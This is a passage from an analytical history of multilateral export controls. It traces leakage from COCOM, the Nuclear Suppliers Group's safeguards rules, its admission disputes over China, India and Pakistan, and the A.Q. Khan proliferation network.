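Toshiba's decision illustrates the model's reasoning. Toshiba refused to sell the machines as long as it believed nobody else would. Once French firms had sold them, refusing would lose it an order and, as far as it could tell, protect nobody. Toshiba was wrong that refusing would protect nobody if the French machines were less suited to making propellers, and the American response suggests that officials in Washington believed the Japanese sale had made a difference. The competitor that lowered p came from another COCOM member. COCOM's procedure could not stop this, because the French firms broke the rules instead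 of asking for an exception, and Toshiba then did the same.

### Producers outside the group

Switzerland and Sweden both made some of the goods on COCOM's lists. They stayed out of COCOM to protect their neutrality but cooperated with it informally. Switzerland quietly agreed in 1951 to limit its strategic exports. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, neither country was willing to make a formal commitment or to permit a sale that would cause a serious confrontation with COCOM's members.

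Soviet buyers also used neutral countries as a route for goods from elsewhere. They set up dummy companies and moved American equipment through several countries. In 1983, a VAX computer passed through South Africa, West Germany and Sweden before American authorities intervened. In 1976, a Defense Department task force had proposed that the United States send neutral countries only the technology it would be willing to send directly to communist ones. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, point out that this would have put all non-members under nearly the same controls as the Soviet Union, at great cost to American exporters.

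The United States relied instead on re-export licences. Foreign firms needed American permission to resell American goods and, in some cases, to sell their own products that contained American parts or designs. In 1971, for example, the British government had to ask for an American licence before John Brown Engineering could sell China gas turbines built with General Electric components and know-how. The United States granted the licence, and the firm signed a £3.5 million contract. Galeev and Sastry note that the United States was the only one of the 17 members with such rules. French officials complained that the rules let American agencies delay French sales while American multinationals supplied the same customers from their European subsidiaries.

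Re-export rules could not stop a foreign producer that needed no American parts. The US Export Administration Act of 1979 addressed this case with a foreign-availability test, which barred the government from restricting goods that were freely available abroad in comparable quality and sufficient quantity, unless the president found that lifting the controls would harm national security. Even the Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports* accepted this limit, provided that the foreign goods were truly comparable and nobody could cut off the supply.

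Officials disagreed about when that point had come. During the 1980s, the Defense Department insisted on keeping controls on personal computers, which, as *The Economist* observed in 1984, anyone could buy in a thousand places. By the end of the decade, firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore were making these computers in large numbers. The Commerce Department lifted controls on one common class of desktop computer in 1989, after finding that buyers could get comparable models from outside COCOM.

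The United States also tried to bring new producers under the rules without making them members. In the 1980s it offered them easier access to American technology if they ran export controls comparable to COCOM's, and South Korea, Singapore and several neutral European countries made such arrangements. The offer appealed to them because their electronics industries depended on American components and customers. A producer with its own technology and a large home market would have had less reason to accept.

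Outside producers probably did less damage to COCOM than its members did. Firms based in the United States and West Germany helped build the Soviet Union's most advanced semiconductor plant. The milling machines came from France, Japan and Norway, and Britain broke the China list. Until personal computers became a mass-market product, few states outside COCOM could make the goods that mattered most.

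### Did the embargo work?

Most attempts to measure COCOM's effect start with the American lead in microelectronics. The Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisition of Western technology had cut that lead from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Its estimate relied on the "Farewell" papers, which an insider in the KGB's technology branch had passed to the West. In the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were seeking foreign technology, and a CIA official said in 1982 that intelligence operations had supplied about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands.

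The estimate came from the department that most wanted tighter controls, and it is hard to reconcile with an earlier one. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the department's export-control work, estimated that controls had contributed to an American lead in electronics of two to five years. If the lead was already that short, it cannot have shrunk steadily from 10 years towards 5 over the following decade. The two figures may measure different things, such as the date of a first laboratory sample and the date of mass production. Neither shows what the lead would have been without an embargo, so a shrinking lead might mean that the controls failed, or that Soviet engineers would have caught up sooner without them.

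In a 1981 book that Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, the economist Philip Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development because it helped to delay Soviet progress. The book was too early to cover the 1980s. Delay is also a more modest aim than preventing the Soviet Union from becoming a military rival, which COCOM did not do.

Others think Soviet institutions mattered more than the embargo. Levin and colleagues found that even studies designed to detect an effect of export controls on Soviet technology found little evidence of a large effect. They argue mainly that the technological gap persisted both when Washington relaxed its controls in 1969 and when it tightened them about ten years later. Adopting a new process put factory managers' quotas at risk. Hanson's study of the chemical industry found that imported plants led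 to more imports rather than to Soviet copies. Galeev and Sastry report from Soviet archives that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all tried to get the same IBM computer.

These two explanations overlap. An engineer who obtained a computer through a dummy company usually had no manufacturer to call when it broke down and often had unreliable manuals. The embargo therefore made technology harder to absorb, because it led to secrecy and smuggling. Nobody has worked out how much of the Soviet failure to absorb technology would have remained under open trade, but the experience of the chemical industry, which imported whole plants legally, suggests that much of it would have.

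Galeev and Sastry write that COCOM "worked" for all practical purposes, although most of their essay describes its failures. They seem to mean that the West kept its lead for 45 years. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* attributes some of the embargo's effect to how little the two blocs traded. Trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded about 10 per cent of COCOM members' total trade, so most firms lost little by complying. European and Japanese officials told OTA in 1979 that removing COCOM would make little difference, because the Soviet Union had few goods the West wanted and its bureaucracy was hard to deal with.

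The political scientists Lind and Mastanduno use this history to argue that controls on China will be harder to sustain. They say that controls tend to widen until allies stop cooperating, that the target finds ways around them, and that enforcement sets allies against one another. The record supports the claim about widening less well than the other two. COCOM's embargo list was about half as long in 1976 as in 1952, partly because of European pressure. The widening happened mostly in American policy. From the late 1970s the Defense Department wanted to control manufacturing know-how as well as finished products, but other members objected that their governments had no legal authority to do this. American controls were therefore often broader than COCOM's, and allied firms took some of the business that American firms lost. When President Carter refused to let Sperry-Univac sell a computer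 to the Soviet news agency TASS in 1978, a French firm eventually won the contract.

### The end of COCOM

The Soviet threat, which had held the group together, faded quickly after the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. President George H. W. Bush proposed removing a large part of the industrial list, and the other members agreed. In 1992 they set up a forum to work on export controls with the former Soviet states, the countries the embargo was meant to weaken. The members dissolved COCOM on 31 March 1994. Most kept its lists in national law until 1996, when they joined its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, along with Russia.

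## The Nuclear Suppliers Group: admitting new suppliers and the concessions made

Unlike COCOM, the Nuclear Suppliers Group included the Soviet Union from its first meeting. Its members shared only the worry that a customer would use a civilian purchase to build a bomb. They dealt with other producers mainly by admitting them, and usually had to make concessions to do so.

### Secret talks in London

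India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from CIRUS, a reactor acquired with Canadian and American help. Ten weeks later, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and his planning staff came up with the idea of a suppliers' meeting, according to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based largely on British archives.

The Zangger Committee already had a list of nuclear goods, but its job was to interpret the NPT, which France had not signed. Charles Van Doren, an American official, told the British that the committee's approach was unacceptable to France because of this link to the treaty. The United States therefore invited France, Britain, Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany to separate talks in London, which began in secret in 1975.

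The talks would have achieved little without France, which was selling Pakistan a reprocessing plant and could have supplied buyers that the other six turned away. The French government took part but refused to create any institution, to tie its exports to the NPT, which it considered discriminatory, or to join anything like a COCOM for nuclear technology. It was willing to harmonise rules so that no supplier could win orders by being lax.

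The hardest question was whether to require full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. If inspectors check only what a country imports, it can run an inspected foreign reactor beside an uninspected one of its own. Before the September 1975 meeting, British officials counted four of the seven governments in favour of the requirement, and two more that would agree if France did. Britain considered a "contamination" rule, under which any facility that handled inspected material would come under inspection. American officials doubted that this rule would work, but hoped France would dislike it enough to accept a compromise that required full-scope safeguards only from buyers of sensitive equipment. France accepted neither plan, and around 28 November it agreed to guidelines that did not require full-scope safeguards.

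The guidelines covered exports to states without nuclear weapons. The buyer's government had to promise not to use the goods in any nuclear explosion, including the "peaceful" kind that India said it had carried out. It also had to accept IAEA safeguards on the goods, protect them against theft and give assurances about passing them on. An imported enrichment plant could not enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent. Suppliers were to "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, but the guidelines did not ban such sales.

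In November 1975 the members also agreed to look for new members among states that had asked to join, could supply nuclear goods or would probably accept the group's aims. Belgium, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden joined first, followed by Poland and Switzerland. Members left out Australia, which had uranium to sell, because inviting it would have meant also inviting South Africa, Niger and Gabon. The United States hesitated over Brazil, partly because it did not want Soviet delegates to hear about its dealings there. The group had 15 members by the time the IAEA published the guidelines in February 1978. Most of the states it had left out were those whose exports the members found hardest to predict.

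### Fourteen years without a full meeting

The group held a full meeting in September 1977 and did not hold another until March 1991, though a working group met once in 1978.

Stewart blames France's refusal to accept full-scope safeguards for the gap. That explains why the guidelines stayed incomplete, but his documents suggest that the United States was as responsible for ending the meetings. President Carter, who took office in January 1977, cared most about stopping reprocessing. He moved the subject to a new international study of the nuclear fuel cycle, and his senior non-proliferation official, Joseph Nye, later told Stewart that this had kicked the safeguards question "into the long grass". West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union wanted to keep meeting. French officials argued that more meetings would annoy developing countries, but in 1978 they told the British that they would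 not block one if the others generally wanted it. By then France had given up the sale of the reprocessing plant to Pakistan, which was what the United States had most wanted from it.

Pakistan switched to enriching uranium in centrifuges, and it bought ordinary industrial parts that were not on any nuclear export control list. One was the inverter, a device that controls electric motors in lifts and other machines. Some high-frequency models can also drive centrifuges. The British government knew by 1976 that Pakistan might be looking for them. In 1978 it put inverters under export control. It had no group through which to coordinate with other governments, so it wrote to them one at a time, first to five whose firms made inverters and then to six whose firms might make them.

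Controls on such dual-use goods spread slowly and unevenly through the 1980s. In 1981 Britain proposed to the Zangger Committee that it control centrifuge components, but the committee could deal only with equipment made specially for nuclear use. Stewart thinks the suppliers would probably have coordinated these controls in the Nuclear Suppliers Group if it had kept meeting.

That is plausible for the 1980s but less so for the first years, since Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978. Britain also had reasons to avoid the group. It did not want to tell the Soviet Union, a member, which might have used the matter to draw Pakistan closer, and it knew that France preferred informal approaches. Even if the group had met every year, its members might not have discussed Pakistan's orders frankly.

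### The rules of 1992 and the members of the 1990s

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had run a secret weapons programme with the help of imported dual-use goods. The Netherlands invited the suppliers to The Hague that March. Russian officials at first suggested bringing in large customers such as India, then accepted the existing membership.

France had changed its position by then. In March 1991 it told the others it was ready to accept full-scope safeguards, and it joined the NPT in August 1992. At Warsaw in April 1992 the members made full-scope safeguards a condition of all significant new nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons. They also adopted a separate list of 67 categories of dual-use goods and a duty to consult before making a sale that another member had refused. The United States and West Germany already required full-scope safeguards,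 so the rule changed little for the largest Western sellers.

The members left two exceptions. A supplier could still sell items essential to the safety of an existing plant, and Russia used this argument to sell fuel to India. The rule also exempted contracts made by 3 April 1992 or, for a government that joined later, before it adhered to the guidelines. China later relied on this second exception, known as grandfathering. Grandfathering makes joining easier, but it also gives a prospective member a reason to sign contracts before it joins.

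In 1993 the members settled how to admit others. All of them must agree to the invitation, and the newcomer must accept both sets of guidelines. NTI adds that a state which accepts only the first set may attend meetings but not take a full part. The group's own history, which the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026) reprints, lists five factors for members to consider. A candidate should:

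- be able to supply listed items, or have them pass through its territory;
- follow the guidelines;
- have an export control law that puts them into effect;
- belong to the NPT, a regional nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaty or an equivalent agreement, and comply with it fully;
- support international efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

A new member gets a seat at the plenary, an equal vote, the other members' notices of refused exports, and intelligence about suspicious buyers. Membership does not make nuclear goods easier to obtain. Most members import much of what they need and must give the same assurances as non-members.

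Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and South Korea, the kind of states the founders had worried about, all joined in the mid-1990s. South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them, and Argentina and Brazil had run nuclear programmes that inspectors could not fully see. All four had accepted full-scope safeguards before joining. Brazil joined in 1996, two years before it joined the NPT, on the basis of the Latin American treaty and an inspection agreement that covered all its nuclear material. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa have each chaired the group since 2022.

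The Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted South Africa, Argentina and Brazil only after they had changed their nuclear policies, and it made no concessions in its rules to bring them in. The group probably deserves little credit for the policy changes themselves. South Africa gave up its weapons as apartheid was ending, and Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear plants to each other after military rule had ended in both countries.

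### China and the Chashma reactors

China joined in 2004, when it was already a nuclear exporter. It had been issuing regulations on nuclear and dual-use exports since the 1990s, so it had the laws the group asks for well before it became a member.

China's main customer was Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and does not accept full-scope safeguards. From 1993 China built a 325 MW power reactor at Chashma, in Punjab, which began operating in 2000. Work on a second started in December 2005, more than a year after China joined the group, under an agreement that members accepted as grandfathered. NTI writes that such Chinese and Russian contracts dated from before the group existed, but this cannot be right for Chashma. To be grandfathered, a contract only had to predate the full-scope safeguards rule or the seller's membership.

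In October 2008 China agreed to supply Pakistan with two more reactors of 320 to 340 MW each, according to Hautecouverture's *Où va le Groupe des fournisseurs nucléaires ?* (2014). China presented them as part of cooperation begun before 2004. On that reading a state can grandfather a whole relationship as well as a contract, and the exception has no obvious end. An American journalist then reported that the two countries had agreed in February 2013 on a further reactor, of 1,000 MW, and the Chinese foreign ministry did not deny it when reporters asked in March. By 2022 China had also built two reactors of about 1,100 MW each near Karachi, hundreds of miles from Chashma.

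The other members had no way to stop these sales, though the harm is easy to overstate. IAEA inspectors check the Chinese-built reactors, so Pakistan cannot readily take plutonium from them for weapons. But China has set aside the condition that a buyer must open all its nuclear facilities to inspection, which was the group's main gain since the 1970s.

Nobody can know what China would have sold if it had not joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. Before then, it had made no commitments to the group and was freer to export. Membership may have discouraged sales to other customers, but it did not stop the trade that mattered most to the Chinese government.

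### The exception for India

The suppliers first met because of India, and for more than thirty years most of them sold it almost nothing nuclear. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that they wanted to resume civilian nuclear trade. The two governments reached an agreement in July 2007. Before Congress could approve it, American law required an inspection agreement between India and the IAEA, which the agency's board accepted on 1 August 2008, and an exception from the suppliers' rules.

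The group had 45 members by then, and any of them could have refused. Hautecouverture names eight that were reluctant to give India the "clean" and unconditional exception it wanted: Austria, China, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland. They gave way on 6 September after three days of talks and a year of American and Indian lobbying.

India pledged to separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and to accept inspection of the civilian plants. The number of reactors under inspection was to rise from 6 to 14 by 2014, while 8 military reactors remained exempt. India also said it would follow the group's guidelines, help limit the spread of enrichment and reprocessing, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty ending the production of bomb material. In return, members may sell it listed goods for inspected civilian plants,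 as long as they follow the other guidelines and report the sales to one another.

Hautecouverture considers the moratorium and the work on the treaty to be India's only real concessions, and opponents of the deal found them minimal and vague. This undervalues India's promise to follow the group's export guidelines. India is a capable producer, and that promise covers much of what the group would ask of it as a supplier if it joined. But India was allowed to buy without accepting full-scope safeguards, a condition that members had taken 17 years to agree on.

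China and Pakistan concluded their agreement on the third and fourth Chashma reactors a month later. The reactors had been planned since at least the summer of 2008, before the exception passed but after Washington had begun to promote it, so the agreement may not have been a reply to the exception. The exception certainly made it harder for the United States to object on principle.

### How one member can keep the next one out

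India applied for membership in May 2016, and Pakistan applied on 19 May. The group met in Seoul on 23 and 24 June, made no decision, and agreed to keep discussing how states outside the NPT might take part. India's foreign ministry said that most of the governments that spoke had supported it, and complained of "procedural hurdles persistently raised by one country", as World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* reported. A Chinese spokeswoman replied that members were divided and China's position applied to every state outside the NPT. China led the opposition again in 2017. In January 2019 it said that India must sign the NPT first, which would mean giving up its weapons, because the treaty recognises only states that tested before 1967 as nuclear powers.

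Any member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group can block a new candidate, as any of them could have done to China before it joined in 2004. On joining, China immediately gained the same power over later candidates, with no probation or reduced vote. Mexico and Serbia, which attended their first plenary as members in 2013, have that power too. The majority cannot change the rule to get around an objector, because the change would also need the objector's agreement.

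The order of admission therefore matters, because if India joined first, it could keep Pakistan out permanently. China has pressed for a common rule for all states outside the NPT, which would avoid this. China's position also means that India's record counts for little until members agree on what to do about Pakistan's.

China did not veto the exception in 2008. Hautecouverture's explanation for the difference is that letting other members sell to India did not directly affect the doubters, whereas admitting India would give it a vote equal to theirs on everything the group does. He also thinks Washington has pushed less hard for India's membership than it did for the exception.

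India's supporters argue that the rules do not forbid its entry. *India's Quest for Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)* (Parekh, 2026) points out that no clause obliges a candidate to meet all five factors. This is correct, since the text says only that members should consider these factors "among others". Parekh also notes that France belonged to the group for years before it joined the NPT, but this example is weaker because France was a founder and the factors did not yet exist. Brazil is a better precedent for a member outside the NPT, though it had accepted inspection of all its nuclear material, which India has not. Parekh counts India's membership of the MTCR as an equivalent non-proliferation agreement, but the MTCR is an informal understanding about missiles.

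### Whether admission strengthens the group

Supporters of wide membership say a producer inside the group has at least promised to follow the rules and hears when other members refuse an export. Critics say every new member makes the rules harder to improve. Hautecouverture sees some evidence for the critics. The group changed its rules quickly and substantially in the 1990s, and more slowly and less often after 2000, partly because it had more members.

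A larger group is also more likely to include a member that objects. If each member independently had a 2 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, a group of 15 would pass it 74 per cent of the time, and a group of 48 only 38 per cent. Members do not object at random, however, and adding one government with a strong interest in a particular trade seems to matter more than adding ten without one. In 1975 France alone was enough to block full-scope safeguards in a group of only seven governments, whereas a much larger group adopted them in 1992.

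The timing of the concessions also affected how much leverage members kept. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had met the group's main condition before they joined. China kept its nuclear trade with Pakistan when it joined, and the other members then had nothing left to withhold from it. They also have little left to withhold from India, which has been able to buy reactors and fuel since 2008. Japan, the Netherlands and Switzerland suggested that firmer steps, such as ratifying the treaty that bans nuclear tests, might change their minds about India's membership, but India would gain only a vote and some prestige in return.

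A veto can also keep the rules from being loosened. In *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026), the Argentine diplomat reports that members finished a five-year review of their restrictions on enrichment technology in 2024 and left them unchanged. But this protection fails when a powerful government pushes hard enough, as the Indian exception showed.

### The group in 2026

Members continue to update the group's technical controls. On 21 April 2026 the IAEA published new versions of both sets of guidelines, with the changes members agreed at their 2023, 2024 and 2025 plenaries. In 2025, for example, they adjusted the temperature range that brings a turboexpander, a machine that cools gas by expanding it, under control and added helium to the entry. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) puts agreed changes on its website every year and sends them to the IAEA every three years, and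 each government chooses which of the two dates to follow. A machine can therefore be under control in one member country up to three years before it is in another.

Membership has stayed at 48. Argentina chaired the group in May 2026, and Tropepi's account of the group's work since 2022 mentions list changes, a workshop with industry and a seminar for African governments, but no decision on any candidate. When the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, visited Slovakia in June, his hosts reaffirmed a "constructive approach" to India's membership in a joint statement, India Gazette reported in *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. India had received such promises for ten years but still needed China's support.

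## Nuclear suppliers outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines

Between the Nuclear Suppliers Group's full meetings of 1977 and 1991, several of its members' customers became able to export reactors, fuel or sensitive technology themselves. *Emerging Nuclear Suppliers* (Potter, 1988) named the twelve countries on most specialists' lists of emerging suppliers: Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Taiwan and Yugoslavia. Seven of them had not joined the NPT, so they had never promised to require inspection of what they sold.

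### Argentina and China as sellers

Argentina built its power reactors with German and Canadian technology. It accepted inspection of those plants but refused inspection of anything it had developed alone. *The So-Called Proliferator That Wasn't* (Carasales, 1999) recalls how Argentine negotiators used this difference when a foreign government hesitated over a sale. They told the government that it could approve the export and have international inspectors check the equipment, or Argentina would develop the technology itself, at greater cost and without inspectors. Suppliers frequently gave way. In 1978 the United States stopped selling enriched uranium to countries outside the NPT, and Argentina began building a secret enrichment plant, which it announced in November 1983 (Burr, 2013, *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates*).

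By then Argentina was also an exporter. It supplied Peru with two research reactors, and it agreed to sell Algeria a small reactor with its fuel and to build a fuel plant for Chile. According to *Argentina*, an article in the repository of the country's atomic energy commission, Brazil, Romania, Turkey and Iran had also turned to Argentina for services or equipment, though no important sales had yet followed.

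Carasales, a retired Argentine ambassador, writes that Argentina always required IAEA inspection of its exports, a promise of peaceful use, and its consent to any re-export. The London suppliers had agreed on much the same conditions in the 1970s. Carasales was defending his country's record, but Potter's evidence and Argentina's sale of a reactor to Algeria are consistent with his account. American officials did not object to the reactor because Argentina had provided for inspection, although Algeria was slow to settle the details with the IAEA.

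China entered the market because it needed money. In 1979 its leaders found they could not pay for their modernisation programme and told ministries to start selling surpluses. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) quotes a 1983 American intelligence estimate that China had exported nuclear materials without IAEA inspection since 1981, "mainly to earn hard currency". Newspapers reported sales of enriched uranium to South Africa and Argentina, and of heavy water to Argentina. In 1980, while India was arguing with the Soviet Union about inspection terms for heavy water, China showed a large porcelain urn at an industrial exhibition in Delhi. An adviser to a former Indian prime minister told Potter that it held a ton of heavy water.

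Potter concluded that both countries appeared to have acted responsibly in the few cases he could check. Argentina had accepted inspection of its purchases from China, and had even persuaded China to accept inspection of Argentine exports, which the United States had failed to do. But he stressed how little anyone knew about these sales, and papers released since then support his judgment only for Argentina.

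Algeria, which also bought the Argentine reactor, signed a contract with China in 1983 for a larger one at a remote site in the interior. The two countries arranged no inspections. Documents about the deal reached the US State Department in 1988, but its intelligence bureau misplaced them and found them again only in March 1991, after satellites had photographed the site. The *Washington Times* published the story that April. China and Algeria described a reactor of 10 or 15 megawatts, but the cooling towers looked large enough for a 50-megawatt reactor, which could have produced enough plutonium for at least one bomb a year. China said the question of inspections had not arisen because it was not a member of the IAEA in 1983. Algeria then accepted inspections, which began in 1992, and joined the NPT in 1995. *1991 Controversy over Algerian Nuclear Reactor Led Washington to Seek Chinese Assistance*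 (Burr 2007), the source for this account, leaves open whether Algeria ever wanted a weapon.

American analysts wrote in 1983 that China might have given Pakistan "a fairly comprehensive package of proven nuclear weapon design information", and they thought this might be a special case that grew out of an alliance dating from 1963. China's exports therefore fit both theories about why suppliers sell. China exported most of the uranium and heavy water for money, as Gheorghe would predict, and helped Pakistan because India was their shared enemy, as Kroenig would expect.

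### What brought them under the rules

Argentina began to apply the suppliers' guidelines in 1992 and joined the group in 1994. In June 1993 the group had 29 members and was still considering applications from Argentina and South Africa, according to a British Foreign Office file (*Page 91 from FCO 177-1350* (2023)). Carasales gives nine reasons for Argentina's change of policy and ranks highest President Carlos Menem's decision to align the country with the United States, after which a quarrel with Washington over inspections made no sense.

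Carasales also mentions the Nuclear Suppliers Group's restrictions, which were making foreign technology harder to get. Argentine officials hoped that accepting the rules would bring considerable help from abroad. He calls that hope too optimistic in retrospect, and by then Argentina's run-down nuclear industry had less need of the help. The restrictions had some effect on a government that wanted to import, but they were one of several pressures.

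The United States could offer China two things, ordinary trade and American reactors. During talks in 1991, an American official warned a Chinese vice foreign minister that Washington would consider China's nuclear exports when deciding on its normal trade status. The Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, urged Washington in *Bombs from Beijing* to suspend that status until China made binding commitments. China joined the NPT in 1992.

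The change was not complete. In February 1996 Senator Larry Pressler told the Senate that Chinese state trading companies had sold Pakistan 5,000 ring magnets, which are parts for enrichment machines (Pressler (1996), in *Chinese Nuclear Exports to Pakistan*). Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2004) show that Chinese diplomats had for years denied that China was giving Pakistan nuclear help. The Clinton administration decided that the sale did not warrant sanctions (Kan (1996), in *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*).

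The United States did better with an inducement. It had concluded a nuclear cooperation agreement with China in 1985, but Congress would not let the agreement take effect until the president had certified China's conduct. China promised in 1996 to stop assisting facilities that inspectors could not visit, and it changed its export rules in 1997. President Clinton told Congress in January 1998 that China had made "substantial strides". In the model, the American offer reduced P because a sale to Pakistan now put a larger trade at risk. China joined the group in 2004.

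### The Khan network as a supply chain

Pakistan also went from buying nuclear technology to selling it, but through a network that combined a state laboratory with private firms. In the 1970s, the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan worked at the Dutch plant of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. In 1975 he took to Pakistan design information and a list of the firms that supplied Urenco's parts. The list was as useful as the designs because Pakistan then knew which firms to approach. His laboratory at Kahuta built two models of centrifuge, and from the late 1980s or 1990s he and his associates sold the technology abroad.

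*Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) reconstructs each participant's role in the network, mostly from press reports and a Malaysian police investigation. The table also shows whether each country belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2003, when the network shipped its last big delivery.

| Place | Part in the chain | Member in 2003? |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Urenco's plant, the source of the designs and the list of suppliers | Yes |
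| Pakistan | Khan's laboratory, which built the machines and sold off old ones | No |
| Germany, Switzerland, Britain | Engineers and consultants, some of them former colleagues of Khan | Yes |
| Malaysia | A factory that made centrifuge components | No |
| Dubai | The network's broker, and the port that hid where goods were going | No |
| Turkey | A firm that reportedly bought motors and other electrical parts | Yes |
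| South Africa | A supplier company | Yes |

The broker in Dubai was Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman whom President George W. Bush called the network's "chief financial officer and money launderer". Each firm could treat its contract as ordinary business. A European consultant could legally advise an engineering company in Dubai, and a Malaysian factory could make precision parts, as long as nobody learned what the parts were for. Membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group made little difference, because engineers in member countries sold advice and filled small orders, and licensing officers saw no shipment to a suspicious buyer.

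Iran bought two containers of surplus Pakistani equipment for $3 million in 1994 and 1995. North Korea reportedly received designs and components from about 1998, which seem to have been part of the payment for missile plans it had already given Pakistan. That missile could reach much more of India than the Chinese ones could. Khan's network offered Libya, its largest customer, a complete enrichment plant and earned about $100 million from the country. It also sold Libya a workable bomb design, probably one that China had given Pakistan, and had reportedly offered a design to Iraq in 1990.

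Khan's supply network came to light through its dealings with Iran and Libya. Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became public in August 2002, and IAEA inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium there the next year. Iranian officials said the traces had come with second-hand equipment, in effect admitting that they had a foreign supplier. Libya approached Britain in March 2003, hoping to escape sanctions. In October 2003 a search of the German-owned ship *BBC China* at Taranto, Italy, found components for several thousand centrifuges bound for Libya. The search missed a consignment from Turkey, which officials found only when the ship reached Tripoli in March 2004. Libya gave up its weapons programme in December 2003 and handed over its records, and Khan confessed in early 2004.

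Pakistan's government said little about its own part. Braun and Chyba find it hard to believe that Khan acted alone, since North Korea received the technology in return for missiles that the Pakistani armed forces wanted, and the dealings continued under three governments. The sale to Libya looks more like private business, which a model of governments weighing harm against profit does not cover.

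### The reactor in Syria

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria. American officials said in April 2008 that it had held a nearly finished reactor, much like the one North Korea uses to make plutonium, and that North Koreans had helped to build it. They said the cooperation began in about 1997. They had little confidence that Syria meant the reactor for weapons, because they had not found a plant for extracting the plutonium, but they saw no other good use for the reactor.

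Syria denied the allegations and cleared the site. The IAEA concluded in May 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its board referred the matter to the UN Security Council, which took no action. In September 2025, after a change of government in Damascus, the agency reported that it had found particles of industrially processed uranium in samples from another Syrian site that it suspected was connected to the reactor.

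This was a sale between two governments, North Korea's and Syria's, and neither country belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Syria was a party to the NPT and broke its obligation to declare the reactor. North Korea had made no commitments to the group, and the Security Council banned its nuclear exports only in October 2006, when construction was already well advanced. Intelligence agencies discovered the project late, and an airstrike stopped it.

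### Proliferation rings and their critics

Braun and Chyba describe these dealings as two "proliferation rings", groups of developing countries that trade weapons technology among themselves. One ring consisted of North Korea's missile customers and the other of buyers of Pakistani enrichment technology. Barter between Pakistan and North Korea joined the two. A buyer could later become a supplier. North Korea, which had bought centrifuge technology, reportedly shipped uranium to Libya in 2001 for use in centrifuges that the Khan network was selling.

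They argue that each country in a ring lacks some part of a weapons programme, such as a missile, a source of bomb fuel or a warhead design, and can get it faster and more cheaply through trade than through research. As the members become better at manufacturing, they need fewer goods from the established suppliers, and eventually the trade will "render the current export control regimes moot". They cite a CIA estimate that North Korea had begun its centrifuge programme in 2000 and could be producing bomb fuel by the middle of the decade. Pakistan had needed about 13 years to reach that point.

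Braun and Chyba were less sure about the future than about the mechanism. They acknowledged that the rings might be the work of "a few last hard cases", but advised governments to act as if more would follow, partly because copies of the warhead design might still be circulating.

Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, argues almost the opposite in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. He examines the Khan network, where the spread of technology should have done the most damage, and finds that the network slowed its customers down. Urenco had already abandoned the design that Khan stole. The plans were incomplete and omitted the designers' reasons for choosing particular materials and dimensions. Pakistan dropped a simpler design of its own to use them, and by one estimate lost several years. Iran and Libya inherited the same faults,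 along with used and broken parts. Khan himself said that both lacked the infrastructure and trained people they needed.

The network was also easy to watch, because its customers all needed the same parts. American and British intelligence agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and they followed the cargo of the *BBC China* from the factory. What they learned about the machines later helped with the sabotage of Iran's plant. Montgomery adds that North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium produced without Khan's help. He concludes that the net effect was a success for non-proliferation.

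He is right about the number of bombs. Libya got none, and of the three known customers only North Korea has built any. The CIA's forecast was also too early, since North Korea was probably not making its own centrifuge parts until about 2009. But whether the network slowed its customers depends on what they would have done without it. Pakistan had a simpler design to go back to. Libya, by Khan's account, had neither the people nor the industry for any design, so it is hard to see how the network slowed it.

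Iran is the harder case for Montgomery. It had built no bomb by June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked its enrichment plants, but the IAEA estimated that it held more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Its programme had begun with Khan's machines, so a poor design acquired early can still take a programme a long way over thirty years. Montgomery also acknowledges that enrichment has probably enlarged North Korea's arsenal.

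The evidence is weakest for the last step of Braun and Chyba's argument, that the rings would stop depending on established suppliers. When North Korea wanted parts for about 4,000 centrifuges, its agents bought British-made aluminium tubes from a German company, with papers naming a Chinese aircraft maker as the customer. Officials traced the shipment and stopped it in Egypt. Khan's supply chain ran through five or six member countries. No comparable ring has come to light since the Syrian reactor, though both of these ran for years before the public heard of them.

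### What outsiders have promised

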